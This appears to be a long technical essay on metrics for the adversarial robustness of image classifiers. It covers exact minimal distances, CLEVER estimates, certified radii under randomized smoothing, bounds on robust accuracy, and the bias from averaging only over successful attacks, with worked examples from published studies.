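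In the two-pixel example, let the lead of "bright" over "dark" be the sum of the pixels minus 1. The original image has a lead of −0.3, so reaching a lead of κ requires a change of at least (0.3 + κ)/√2, which is 0.21 for κ = 0 and 0.42 for κ = 0.3. The found distance doubles even though the classifier and its minimal distances stay the same.

Carlini and Wagner used κ = 0 when they wanted short distances and raised it to make adversarial examples transfer. Nearly all examples transferred between two undefended MNIST networks at κ = 20, but transfer to a distilled network took κ = 40. They give no conversion from κ to distance, so readers can't correct a mean distance for the choice of κ.

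### Exact minima

Attacks give upper bounds on the minimal distance, but a lower bound requires a proof that no misclassified image lies within some distance. Carlini and colleagues, in their work on provably minimal adversarial examples, narrowed the gap between the two bounds by repeated halving. They started with a range from zero to the distance found by a C&W attack, then used Reluplex, a verification program, to check whether any image within the midpoint distance received the target label. If Reluplex found one, they lowered the upper end of the range; if none existed, they raised the lower end. They stopped when the two ends were less than 0.001 apart, which takes about six checks when the attack's distance is 0.042.

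Each question takes a lot of computation to answer, so they used an MNIST network with fewer than 100 hidden neurons. Ten images with nine target labels each gave 90 searches per network and norm. The table shows the three sets of searches in which enough finished to be useful.

| Network and norm | Searches finished | Mean, C&W | Mean, exact | Average improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, L∞ | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
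| Adversarially trained, L∞ | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
| Adversarially trained, L1 | 64 of 90 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |

L1 is the sum of the absolute changes to all pixels. On average, C&W came fairly close, but in many individual cases the exact distance was 30% or 40% shorter than the one it found. If the attack did badly on an image for one target label, it often did badly for others. For the digit 9 on the adversarially trained network, the exact distances were 21% to 47% shorter. So a 12% error in the mean can accompany a much larger error in the maximum.

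The 12% may not apply more widely, because the experiment didn't cover L2, the norm for which C&W works best, and because the finished searches on the ordinary network were not a random sample. Their mean C&W distance was 0.042, compared with 0.063 over all 90 searches, which implies a mean of about 0.078 for the 52 unfinished ones. The exact minimum distance is therefore unknown for most of the inputs with the largest C&W distances, which determine the maximum.

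C&W estimated the ratio between the two networks' mean distances more accurately than the distances themselves. On the 35 searches that finished for both networks, adversarial training raised the exact mean from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. The means found by C&W rose from 0.042 to 0.18, a factor of 4.3. The attack overestimated both means by about the same proportion, so the errors nearly cancelled. They won't cancel when a defence makes the attack itself less effective, as with the first network in Brendel and colleagues' comparison. Although the exact mean quadrupled, 7 of the 35 exact distances became shorter after adversarial training, by 12.8% on average.

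Exact methods remain limited to small networks. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text*, a 2019 review, calls the halving procedure the "ground truth attack" and notes that later methods made it more efficient. But the underlying problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes a choice that researchers also faced in 2017, between approximate bounds and much longer running times. In 2025, Bosman and colleagues' verifier could handle small MNIST networks but often failed to finish on CIFAR-10 ones.

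### Estimating both ends

For larger networks, one can at least estimate a lower bound on the minimal distance. Siedel and colleagues paired their attack distances with CLEVER, which uses a limit on how fast a network's scores can change. In the two-pixel classifier, for example, the correct label leads by 0.3 and the lead can shrink by at most 1.41 per unit of distance, so the label can't change within 0.3/1.41 = 0.21. The slope is the same everywhere in that classifier but varies in a real network, so CLEVER measures it at random points around the image and uses extreme value statistics to estimate the steepest slope. Because the result is an estimate, it may exceed the minimal distance.

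The comparison used 500 CIFAR-10 images. The last column gives the share of images whose supposed lower bound was larger than the attack distance, and so was certainly wrong.

| Network and norm | Mean attack distance | Mean CLEVER estimate | Certainly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, L2 | 0.146 | 0.090 | 15% |
| Trained on random alterations, L2 | 0.305 | 0.161 | 17% |
| Adversarially trained, L2 | 1.778 | 0.402 | 14% |
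| Ordinary, L∞ | 0.0052 | 0.0042 | about 15% |
| Trained on random alterations, L∞ | 0.0102 | 0.0128 | 54% |

In the last row, even the mean "lower bound" is above the mean attack distance. Siedel and colleagues suspect that training on random noise made the network look smooth at randomly chosen points but not in the directions an attack would take. More sampling reduced the errors in L2 but took much longer. For the ordinary network, the fastest setting took a quarter of an hour and was wrong for 37% of images, while the most thorough took 18.5 hours and was still wrong for 15%.

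If the bounds are valid and one model's mean lower bound is above another's mean attack distance, the first model has the larger mean minimal distance, however weak the attacks were. In L2, the adversarially trained network meets this condition against the other two networks, with a mean lower bound of 0.402 against their mean attack distances of 0.146 and 0.305. Because CLEVER's bounds are sometimes wrong, this is good evidence but not proof. The bracket for the adversarially trained network is also wide, from 0.4 to 1.8, and its upper end depends partly on how failed attacks are counted. For the 4% of images on which both attacks failed, Siedel and colleagues entered the largest distance found on any other image.

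### Average certified radius

Randomized smoothing provides guarantees for large networks by changing the classifier. It adds random Gaussian noise to an image many times, with standard deviation σ, and returns the label that the network gives most often. Suppose the network gives that label to a share p of the noisy copies, with p above one half. Then no change with an L2 length below

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

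can alter the result, where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, R is 0.64. This is the certified radius, a lower bound on the minimal distance of the smoothed classifier, though not of the original network.

In practice, researchers estimate p from N noisy copies and use a cautious value with at most a 0.1% chance of being too high. The radius therefore has a ceiling even if every copy gets the same label. At the usual N of 100,000, the ceiling is about 3.8σ, or 1.9 for σ = 0.5. As with a fixed-budget attack, the largest figure in the results may just reflect the settings.

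The choice of formula matters too. The one above assumes that all the remaining copies received a single other label. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) compares it with the version that uses the shares of the two most frequent labels, $p_1$ and $p_2$:

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_1)-\Phi^{-1}(p_2)\right).$$

This radius is never smaller than the one from the simpler formula. With σ = 1, $p_1$ = 0.6 and $p_2$ = 0.1, it is 0.77 instead of 0.25. It can also certify some images for which $p_1$ is below one half.

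The average certified radius (ACR) is the mean certified radius over the test set, with misclassified images counted as zero. Each radius is a guaranteed distance, so a weak attack can't inflate the average. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2024) argues that easy images can inflate it.

They first prove that a classifier which always returns the same label can have an arbitrarily large ACR, given enough noisy copies. Every copy gets the same label, so the estimate of p approaches 1 as the number of copies N grows, and $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ grows without limit. The radius therefore keeps growing for images whose true label is the one returned, while all other images count as zero. Their example compares this constant classifier with one that labels every image correctly with p = 0.9, using two equally common classes and σ = 1.

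| Noisy copies per image | ACR, constant classifier | ACR, p = 0.9 on every image |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

The order changes twice, and beyond 200 copies the constant classifier stays ahead. At 100,000 copies its ACR is about 1.9, while the other classifier's can't exceed 1.28. The theorem is less alarming in practice, because the constant classifier gets half the images wrong before any attack, which checking its accuracy would reveal.

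Their point about realistic models is more worrying. The radius rises very steeply as p approaches 1. With σ = 1 and the usual 100,000 copies, raising p from 0 to 0.49 on a hard image adds nothing to the ACR, and raising it from 0 to 0.76 adds about as much as raising it from 0.99 to 0.999 on an easy image.

Sun and colleagues then built a training method around this weakness. They started from ordinary training on noisy images, dropped the hard images partway through, showed the network images with large radii more often, and searched for difficult noise on the easy ones. On CIFAR-10 this gave the highest ACR of all the methods they compared at each of three noise levels. These are the results for σ = 1, with CAT-RS as the best earlier method:

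| Training | ACR | Accuracy at radius 0 | at 0.5 | at 1.0 | at 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy images only | 0.534 | 51.5% | 36.5% | 23.8% | 6.0% |
| CAT-RS | 0.815 | 43.2% | 37.2% | 31.0% | 19.3% |
| Sun and colleagues' method | 0.844 | 42.0% | 36.5% | 31.1% | 20.6% |

The ACR is the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius, and the two methods' curves also cross here. The new method's ACR is 58% higher than that of plain noise training, but its certified accuracy is lower at every listed radius below 0.5 and higher only above 0.5.

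A higher ACR doesn't always mean lower certified accuracy at small radii. At σ = 0.5, dropping the hard images, with no other change, raised the ACR from 0.525 to 0.627. It also raised certified accuracy at every radius where it wasn't already zero, including from 65.7% to 68.4% at radius 0. At σ = 1, the same step lowered accuracy at small radii.

Sun and colleagues want the field to stop using the average certified radius (ACR). They reviewed 13 conference papers from 2020 to 2024. Ten customised the model and claimed the best results, and seven of those based the claim on the ACR even though their certified accuracy was not better at every radius. Sun and colleagues accept that the field has made real progress at large radii.

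Siedel and colleagues argue the opposite, in favor of averaging, but for attack distances rather than certified ones. At an L∞ budget of 8/255, their ordinary network had a robust accuracy of 0% and the one trained on random alterations had 1.4%. The two look almost equally weak by that measure, although the second had twice the mean distance. Siedel and colleagues recommend the mean distance at least for models with similar robust accuracy. The models in the table above don't meet that condition, because plain noise training and the method with the highest ACR differ in accuracy by 9.5 percentage points at radius 0.

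## Which number supports a claim about a norm-bounded ball?

The right number depends on whether the claim is about the attack or the model. A claim that the attack stayed within distance ε of every input covers only the images the attack generated, while a claim that the model resists every change up to ε covers all the images in the ball, including any that no attack has tried.

The right number for the claim about the attack is the maximum found distance over all the generated images, because if the maximum is at most ε, so is every other distance. A mean below ε doesn't establish this. Suppose an attack finds the exact minimal distances for models A and B, and ε is 1.0. The mean is 1.0 for A and 0.9 for B, so neither exceeds ε. B's largest distance is 1.0, so all ten of its adversarial examples lie inside their balls, but three of A's, at 1.2, 1.5 and 3.5, lie outside.

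The difference matters when someone claims to have broken a defence. In their guidelines, Carlini and colleagues give the example of a defence claimed to be robust to L2 changes of at most 1.5. An attack has to stay within that limit to refute the claim, which doesn't cover larger changes. If A were this defence, nine of the ten adversarial examples would count against it and the one at 3.5 would not, whatever the mean.

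The smallest minimal distance supports the claim about the model, because if it is above ε, no change of size ε or less breaks any of the inputs. A weaker claim, about a share of the inputs, needs the robust accuracy at ε. Neither the mean nor the maximum can establish either claim. At ε = 0.5, A is the less robust model even though its mean and maximum are higher. A mean and maximum above ε are not enough either. At ε = 0.85, half of B's images fail, although both figures are higher than 0.85.

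The mean and the maximum can still disprove a claim of robustness. At least one input has a found distance no greater than the mean, so a mean of 1.0 proves that a change of size 1.0 or less fools the model on at least one input. If the attack succeeded on every input and the largest found distance was 3.5, robust accuracy at ε = 3.5 is zero. Both arguments work with found distances because an input's minimal distance is never larger than its found distance.

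### A ceiling and a floor for robust accuracy

The mean m and the maximum M of the minimal distances also bound the robust accuracy.

Suppose a share s of the inputs have a minimal distance of ε or more. They contribute at least sε to the mean, and the other inputs can't contribute less than zero. So sε is at most m, which gives a ceiling:

$$\text{share at or above }\varepsilon\;\le\;\frac{m}{\varepsilon}.$$

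This is Markov's inequality, and it is informative only when ε is larger than m.

For the floor, let s be the share of inputs with a minimal distance above ε. None of these distances exceeds M, and the remaining ones are at most ε, so m is at most sM + (1 − s)ε. Solving for s gives

$$\text{share above }\varepsilon\;\ge\;\frac{m-\varepsilon}{M-\varepsilon}\qquad(\varepsilon<m).$$

| Budget ε | Floor for A | Actual, A | Floor for B | Actual, B |
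|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 23% | 90% | 87% | 100% |
| 0.50 | 17% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
| 0.75 | 9% | 50% | 60% | 100% |

A has the higher mean, but its larger maximum gives it a much lower floor on robust accuracy at ε = 0.5. If distances can go up to 3.5, a few very resistant images could account for most of a mean of 1.0. A model with one image in six at 3.5 and the rest at exactly 0.5 has the same mean and maximum as A, and its robust accuracy at 0.5 is 17%, so those two numbers can't guarantee a higher floor. A model with one image at 3.5 and nine at about 0.72 also has the same mean and maximum, but its robust accuracy at 0.5 is 100%. A's mean and maximum therefore show only that its robust accuracy at 0.5 is between 17% and 100%. For B, the range is 80% to 100%.

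The ceiling is also loose. At ε = 2.0, it puts A's robust accuracy at no more than 50%, but the actual figure is 10%. The same bound shows that a mean is weak evidence of whether an attack kept to its budget. If the mean found distance is 1.0 and the budget is 1.5, up to two thirds of the adversarial examples could be at the edge of their balls or outside them.

### With found distances, only the ceiling holds

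The floor is guaranteed only if m and M are computed from minimal distances. The fixed-budget attack returns 4.0 for every image of models A and B, so m = M = 4.0 and the formula gives a floor of 100% at every ε below 4.0. But the robust accuracy of A is actually 60% at ε = 0.5, and both models are at zero at ε = 3.9.

The formula fails because found distances are upper bounds. They make the mean too large, which raises the floor. They may also make the maximum too large, which lowers the floor, but the two errors need not cancel. The ceiling still holds. The true mean is no larger than the found mean, so the true share at or above ε is at most the found mean divided by ε.

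The reverse is true of certified distances. Each is at most the minimal adversarial distance, so it is a valid lower bound on that distance but may not be an upper bound. A study can therefore use attack distances to bound robust accuracy from above and certified distances to bound it from below.

Certified distances must be proven, because an estimated lower bound can be wrong. *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (Goodfellow, 2018) shows how. Goodfellow puts a staircase function in front of an ordinary, fragile network, rounding each pixel value to one of 256 levels. This barely changes how the network classifies images. But the staircase is flat everywhere except at its jumps, so CLEVER, which samples slopes at random points, almost surely measures a slope of zero and rates the network as extremely robust.

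CLEVER's theory assumes that the slope is limited, and a jump violates this. Goodfellow therefore replaces the jumps with ramps, which satisfy the assumption but can be made so narrow that random sampling will almost never hit one. Ordinary rounding in a computer can have a similar effect, without any warning. Goodfellow writes that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound", so putting a mean CLEVER score into the formula for the floor does not produce a guarantee.

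### Checking a published table

The ceiling lets a reader check a study that reports both a mean distance and accuracies under attack. Wu and Yu (2019) report both for twelve networks in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness*. On each of MNIST and CIFAR-10, they train a network with one hidden layer and a convolutional network, the usual type for images, in three ways. The first is standard training. The second, Lipschitz regularisation, penalises weights that let the scores change quickly. The third uses their own regulariser, which adds a reward for a larger average margin. The margin is the distance from an input to the decision boundary, so for a correctly classified input it is the minimal distance.

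Their standard convolutional network for MNIST has an average margin of 1.01. Its accuracy under attack is 95.95% at ε = 0.5, 90.48% at 1.0, 88.72% at 1.5 and 87.52% at 2.0. The average margin and the accuracy at ε = 2.0 can't both be right. If 87.52% of the images had minimal distances above 2.0, those images alone would bring the mean to at least 0.8752 × 2.0 = 1.75. A mean of 1.01 allows an accuracy of at most 51% at ε = 2.0.

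Using all four budgets makes the check stricter. The mean is the area under the robustness–perturbation curve. Because the curve never rises, its height between two tested budgets is at least its height at the larger budget. Adding the areas of four strips, each 0.5 wide and as high as the accuracy at its larger budget, therefore gives the smallest mean consistent with the accuracies.

| MNIST network and training | Accuracy at ε = 2.0 | Mean required by that accuracy | Mean required by all four budgets | Reported average margin |
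|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer, standard | 5.06% | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| One hidden layer, Lipschitz | 34.07% | 0.68 | 1.33 | 1.36 |
| One hidden layer, Wu and Yu's | 38.44% | 0.77 | 1.37 | 1.41 |
| Convolutional, standard | 87.52% | 1.75 | 1.81 | 1.01 |
| Convolutional, Lipschitz | 26.96% | 0.54 | 1.35 | 1.34 |
| Convolutional, Wu and Yu's | 97.33% | 1.95 | 1.95 | 1.40 |

The convolutional network with Wu and Yu's regulariser also fails. An average margin of 1.40 allows at most 70% accuracy at ε = 2.0, but the table lists 97.33%. The Lipschitz network's shortfall of 0.01 is too small to be meaningful. On CIFAR-10, only the standard convolutional network fails, as it did before. Its accuracy of 36.27% at ε = 0.4 requires an average margin of at least about 0.145, but the reported one is 0.09.

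Some of the gap might come from how Wu and Yu treat misclassified images. The study has two versions with the same table. In the workshop version, Wu and Yu give misclassified images a negative margin, equal to minus the distance that would correct the label, while in the longer version they average absolute distances. Negative margins would lower the average, but the standard MNIST network misclassifies only 0.86% of images and the estimate caps each distance at 5, so these images can lower the average by at most about 0.04. That still leaves a required mean of 1.71. Negative margins could matter for the CIFAR-10 network, which misclassifies 21% of images. To close the gap, the misclassified images would have to lie 0.26 from the boundary on average, nearly three times the reported average margin, which seems unlikely.

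Nor is sampling error a likely explanation. Wu and Yu estimated margins on 500 randomly chosen images. With distances between 0 and 5, the standard error of the mean is at most about 0.11, and the gap for the standard MNIST network is 0.74. (The cap itself doesn't interfere with the check, since an image capped at 5 still counts as more than 2.0.)

### Missed examples or a low estimate?

Either the attack missed adversarial examples or the margin estimate is too low. Wu and Yu computed the two figures in quite different ways.

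Wu and Yu estimated the margin with a simpler version of CLEVER: they divided the predicted label's lead by the steepest slope they found at 51,200 random points within distance 5 of the image. The estimate can be too low if the steepest spot in such a large ball is far from the path to the boundary, or too high if the random points miss the steepest spot. Wu and Yu say the estimate for the convolutional MNIST network "could be inaccurate", since its average margin stayed between 0.94 and 1.08 during training instead of falling steadily like the others.

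They measured accuracy by running PGD with 1,000 steps of size 0.01 at each budget. They report that more steps hardly changed the result and conclude that 1,000 were enough. That is a sensible test of whether an attack has stopped improving, but an attack that is stuck would pass it too.

PGD can get stuck when a network is very confident. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, explain this with the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, which PGD normally follows. For a correct label y, with scores $z_i$ and probabilities $p_i$, the gradient is

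$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE}=(p_y-1)\,\nabla_x z_y+\sum_{i\ne y}p_i\,\nabla_x z_i.$$

When $p_y$ is close to 1, the other probabilities are close to 0, and so is every term. If the correct label's logit is 20 higher than each of nine others, each wrong label has a probability of about two in a billion, and $p_y$ rounds to exactly 1 in 32-bit arithmetic. The attack then has little or no direction to follow, even if a misclassified image is nearby.

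Croce and Hein showed the effect on a published CIFAR-10 defence. The gradient was zero for almost every pixel value, and PGD was ineffective. When they divided all the network's scores by a constant, which can't change any label, the same attack gave a much lower robust accuracy. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, trace such failures to underflow and rounding. They rescale the scores at each step according to the gap between the two highest, so that the probabilities don't saturate.

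If Wu and Yu's attack used cross-entropy, this could explain why the accuracy of their standard convolutional network drops by only three percentage points as the budget doubles from 1.0 to 2.0. The margin estimate would not have the same problem, because it uses the scores rather than the probabilities. The explanation is uncertain, though, because Croce and Hein also compared losses on defences trained for L2 robustness and found only marginal differences.

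Comparison with other networks gives better evidence that the attack missed examples, whatever the cause. Wu and Yu took the convolutional architecture from Carlini and Wagner, whose L2 attack succeeded on all the MNIST images they tried, with a mean distance of 1.36. With that mean, at most 68% of those images (1.36/2.0) could have a minimal distance of 2.0 or more. Wu and Yu trained their own copy, so its distances will differ somewhat, but for 87.52% of images to reach that distance, standard training would have had to produce a considerably more robust network. Under the same PGD attack, the accuracy of the standard version of LeNet, another small convolutional network, fell from 80.59% at ε = 1.0 to 22.64% at ε = 2.0.

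Missed examples are also common in published evaluations. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack, their own set of attacks, on more than 50 published models. For 13 of them, robust accuracy was more than ten percentage points lower than reported.

Both of Wu and Yu's figures are probably wrong. If Carlini and Wagner's mean of 1.36 is also roughly right for this network, the margin estimate is about a quarter too low and the accuracy at ε = 2.0 is at least 20 percentage points too high.

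Increasing the budget further would be a simple test of the attack. Carlini and colleagues recommend extending the curve until the attack succeeds on every image, as any attack should when it can change an image without limit. They also note that the median L2 distance from an MNIST digit to the most similar image with a different label is less than 9. If accuracy were still 87% at ε = 9, the attack would certainly be at fault.

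### A reversed ranking

The Lipschitz-regularised convolutional network for MNIST is more robust than the standard one by average margin (1.34 against 1.01), but far less robust by accuracy at ε = 2.0 (26.96% against 87.52%). Its accuracy is about one point higher than the standard network's at ε = 0.5 and nearly three points lower at ε = 1.0.

Crossing curves like those of models A and B can't explain these figures, although the pattern looks similar. The standard network's accuracies require an area of at least 1.81, so if those accuracies were correct, the standard network would also have the larger mean. A measurement error probably explains the table's apparent conflict between the two summaries of robustness.

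Wu and Yu noticed that Lipschitz regularisation sometimes did worse than standard training. They took this as a sign that limiting the slope alone may not be enough and that training should reward the average margin directly. In their table, this happens at ε = 1.0 and above for the convolutional network on MNIST and at ε = 0.4 for the one on CIFAR-10. This part of their argument is weak because the standard network fails the check in both cases.

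### Average margin against minimum margin

Wu and Yu argue more generally that the average margin indicates robustness better than the minimum margin does. They start from a proof by Soudry and colleagues that, when a straight boundary can separate two classes, gradient descent on a linear classifier approaches the boundary with the largest minimum margin. Standard training therefore ends up maximising the distance from the boundary to the closest training image.

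Wu and Yu trained a linear classifier to tell MNIST 0s from 1s to see what happens to the average margin. Because the boundary is flat, the distances can be computed exactly. The minimum margin rose towards its theoretical limit throughout training. The average margin fell sharply in the first few epochs (passes through the training data) and kept falling even after the classifier had stopped making training errors. Most images ended up closer to the boundary, and the smallest changes that could fool the classifier became harder to see. Someone who tracked only the minimum margin would have thought the classifier was getting more robust. Wu and Yu saw the same pattern in their other networks, except the convolutional one on MNIST. They don't claim that it has to occur, and they point out that the two margins needn't conflict on a very symmetric dataset.

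The linear experiment is convincing evidence that the average can fall while the minimum rises. Whether this makes a classifier less robust depends on the perturbation budget ε. Suppose that training turned model A into model B, raising the minimum from 0.2 to 0.8 and lowering the average from 1.0 to 0.9. By Wu and Yu's reasoning, the model would have become more vulnerable. That would be true at ε = 1.0, where robust accuracy would drop from 30% to zero, but at ε = 0.5 it would rise from 60% to 100%. The claim that a model resists every change up to ε on all the tested inputs depends only on the minimum.

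For real networks, though, a single misclassified test image makes the minimum negative, and it then contains no information about the other images. The average is more useful in that case.

Wu and Yu's table offers a partial test by showing whether the average margin ranks the three training methods in the same order as accuracy under attack. The orders agree in 11 of the 16 comparisons (four architectures at four budgets each), including all eight for the networks with one hidden layer. Four of the five disagreements involve the standard convolutional networks that fail the check. The fifth is on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.1, where Lipschitz regularisation has higher accuracy than Wu and Yu's regulariser (70.84% against 69.59%) but a lower average margin (0.26 against 0.31). Wu and Yu's regulariser has the higher accuracy at the three larger budgets.

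The average margin seems to track robustness fairly well in these networks, although three training methods per architecture are a small sample. The table doesn't include minimum margins, so it can't show that the average tracks robustness better than the minimum does. Wu and Yu also didn't trust the plain average as a training target. Their regulariser stops rewarding a margin once it passes a threshold, so that outliers don't dominate.

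### From tested inputs to untested ones

Even an exact robust accuracy describes only the inputs that someone tested. Suppose a verifier proves that a model resists every change up to ε on 1,000 randomly chosen inputs. If a share p of all possible inputs had a misclassified image in their ball, the chance of drawing 1,000 inputs without a single such case would be

$$(1-p)^{1000}.$$

If a network fails on a fraction p of inputs, the probability of seeing no failures in 1,000 randomly drawn inputs is (1 − p)^1000, which falls to 5% at p = 0.003. At 95% confidence, a perfect result on 1,000 inputs is therefore consistent with a failure rate of up to about 0.3%. This limit rises to about 3% for 100 inputs, the number that Bosman and colleagues used for each network, and to 26% for the ten images of model B at ε = 0.5.

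The same calculation applies to the smallest minimal distance. With 1,000 random inputs, we can be 95% confident that at most about 0.3% of all inputs have a minimal distance below the smallest in the sample. The sample puts no bound on how far below it those distances are.

The floor formula is also harder to apply beyond the test set, because it needs the maximum distance over all inputs, and the largest distance in a sample may be well below that. On MNIST one can use the absolute limit of 28 instead, but with a mean of 1.0, the floor at ε = 0.5 is then only 1.8%.

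Carlini and colleagues give a more extreme example of how random testing misses rare failures. If a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. This is one of their reasons for studying adversaries, who look for failures deliberately. An attack searches deliberately inside each ball, but the balls are still centred on a random sample of inputs.

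Formal proofs have the same limit. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026), a paper on combining verifiers, defines a network's robustness over a dataset as the number of inputs certified as robust divided by the total number of inputs, so the result depends on both the network and the dataset. Carlini and colleagues call this a key limitation of provable methods, because the proofs usually cover a specific set of examples, whereas users care about inputs outside it. In that respect, the proofs are weaker than those in cryptography.

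Testing more inputs reduces the uncertainty, but exact verification is slow. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) proposes verifying several balls together to save time.

When a verifier leaves some inputs undecided, robust accuracy is known only to within a range, even on the test set. Suppose that, out of 1,000 inputs, a verifier certifies 900, an attack breaks 60, and 40 remain undecided. Robust accuracy on these inputs is then between 90% and 94%. Across all inputs from the same source, sampling error widens the range to roughly 88% to 95%.

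All of this assumes that future inputs are drawn at random from the same source as the tested ones. An attacker who can choose the starting image may be able to pick one on which the model fails. At a failure rate of 0.3%, about three in every thousand images would be of this kind.

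## What changes when only successful attacks are averaged?

When an attack fails on an image, there is no found distance to average. Many studies leave such images out and report the success-only mean, which is the average found distance over successful attacks. This mean depends on which images the attack broke, so it can change even when none of the found distances do.

Suppose one attack breaks only model A's five nearest images, at distances of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, and fails on the others. Its success-only mean is 0.40. A second attack finds the same five distances and also breaks images at 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2, so its success-only mean is 0.625. Anyone who takes a smaller mean as the sign of a stronger attack would rank the second attack lower, even though it breaks three more images.

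The arithmetic behind this is simple. If an attack has k successes with mean m and then breaks one more image at distance d, the new mean is

$$m+\frac{d-m}{k+1}.$$

The mean over successful attacks rises whenever a newly broken image's distance d is larger than the previous mean m. Images that only a stronger attack can break often lie farther away than average, so a stronger attack tends to have a larger mean. Averaging only over the images that both attacks broke removes this effect, and both means here are then 0.40, but this comparison leaves out the three other images that the second attack broke.

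### When a defence lowers its own score

The same thing can happen to models. Suppose the attack can change an image by at most 1.0 and finds the exact minimum whenever it is within that cap. It breaks seven of A's images, and the success-only mean is 3.8/7 = 0.54. If a defence then moves the images at 0.8 and 1.0 beyond the cap and leaves the other eight unchanged, the attack breaks five images and the mean falls to 0.40. A looks weaker by this measure, even though two images became harder to attack and none became easier.

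The success-only maximum also falls, from 1.0 to 0.6. Under a cap, this maximum can never exceed the cap, so it gives no information about the images that survived. Without the defence, A and B both have a success-only maximum of 1.0, although the attack broke all ten of B's images and left three of A's unbroken, including the one at 3.5.

When failed attacks are left out, a maximum found distance of 1.0 no longer proves that robust accuracy is zero at ε = 1.0. For example, A's robust accuracy at that ε is 30%.

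### Before and after adversarial training

*Smooth Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues, 2019) calls the success-only mean the conditional average distortion. It covers only correctly classified images on which the attack succeeded, because "distortion makes no sense for a failure". The paper also reports the success rate next to this mean, so readers can see the selection effect. Here are some of its L2 results for a small MNIST network and for InceptionV3, a large ImageNet network, before and after training on adversarial examples from a one-step attack.

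| Network and attack | Success before | Mean before | Success after | Mean after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, FGSM | 89% | 5.02 | 15% | 4.53 |
| MNIST, C&W | 100% | 2.49 | 93% | 3.03 |
| ImageNet, FGSM | 97% | 5.92 | 6% | 6.40 |
| ImageNet, iterated FGSM | 100% | 5.54 | 97% | 29.94 |
| ImageNet, C&W | 99% | 4.91 | 95% | 6.43 |
| ImageNet, smoothed C&W | 99% | 3.00 | 75% | 6.22 |

The first row has the same pattern as model A's defence. Training cut FGSM's success rate from 89% to 15%, but the mean distance also fell by a tenth, which on its own would suggest a less robust network. Zhang and colleagues rely on the success rate and say that training defeated FGSM.

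The means also rank attacks poorly on the trained ImageNet network. FGSM and C&W have nearly the same mean, 6.40 and 6.43, although FGSM succeeded on 6% of the images and C&W on 95%. The smoothed version of C&W, which keeps the changes as smooth as the image underneath, has a slightly lower mean than C&W but failed on a quarter of the images. Iterated FGSM has a mean nearly five times that of FGSM. Some of that gap is real, since a version of PGD that limits the L2 distance succeeded on every image with a mean of only 3.89. But the table doesn't show how much FGSM would have had to change the 94% of images on which it failed.

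In a later experiment, Zhang and colleagues made adversarial examples on the ordinary ImageNet network and tested them on the adversarially trained one. Over its successful attempts, the smoothed attack had a mean distance of 4.63, compared with 10.21 for C&W. The smoothed attack succeeded on 1% of images and C&W on 2%, so the lower mean comes from about ten images.

Their main plots avoid this problem by counting failed attacks. For each distance D, they show the share of all correctly classified images for which the attack found an adversarial example within D. The curve therefore levels off at the attack's success rate, for example 15% or 6%. One minus its height at D is the usual estimate of robust accuracy at that distance among the correctly classified images.

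### Adversarial severity

The severity measure of Bastani and colleagues averages adversarial distance only over inputs that have an adversarial example within a cap, which their experiments set at an L∞ distance of 20 out of 255. They retrained LeNet for two rounds on adversarial examples from their own search algorithm and then measured it with the same algorithm. The frequency, the share of test digits with an adversarial example within the cap, improved from 7.15% to 5.03%. The severity went from 12.4 to 11.7, which counts as a deterioration because a smaller average distance is worse.

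Selection alone could produce these figures. If the distances of the remaining 5.03% didn't change, the digits no longer included in the average had a mean distance of about 14, and excluding these more distant digits lowered the average. Bastani and colleagues treat the two severities as similar and call the retrained network substantially more robust, which seems right.

Their CIFAR-10 result is a better case for using severity, because the frequencies are similar. One round of retraining lowered the frequency only from 61.5% to 59.6%, while the severity improved from 2.82 to 3.88. Selection can't explain that increase, because even if every image that left the average had been at distance zero, the mean would have risen only to 2.91.

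*A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024) keeps the definition of "adversarial severity" with a cap, whereas *Metrics and methods for robustness evaluation of neural networks with generative models* (2020) uses the term for the mean minimal distance over all inputs, with no cap. Model A has a severity of 0.54 with a cap of 1.0, and 1.0 with no cap. A smaller number is worse, so "low severity" in the everyday sense corresponds to a large number.

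### The 134 images in DEEPSEC

Leaving out failures can distort averages of other quantities too. DEEPSEC, a 2019 platform for comparing attacks and defences, made adversarial examples on an undefended network and then tested defended networks on them. In *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform*, an unfinished draft, Carlini examines a comparison of two of its attacks on CIFAR-10, LLC and ILLC. Both push an image towards the label to which the network assigns the lowest probability, LLC in one step and ILLC in many small ones.

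The defended networks averaged 39.4% accuracy on LLC's examples and 58.7% on ILLC's. Accuracy was lower on LLC's examples for every network but one. A reader would naturally conclude that LLC is the stronger attack.

The LLC attack succeeded on only 134 of 1,000 images on the undefended network, and DEEPSEC tested the defended networks on those 134 alone. ILLC succeeded on all 1,000. A network trained on PGD examples had an accuracy of 61.2% against LLC and 83.7% against ILLC, so LLC fooled it on 52 images (38.8% of 134) and ILLC on 163 (16.3% of 1,000). DEEPSEC does not report how this network classifies LLC's other 866 images, so the two percentages don't show which attack is stronger.

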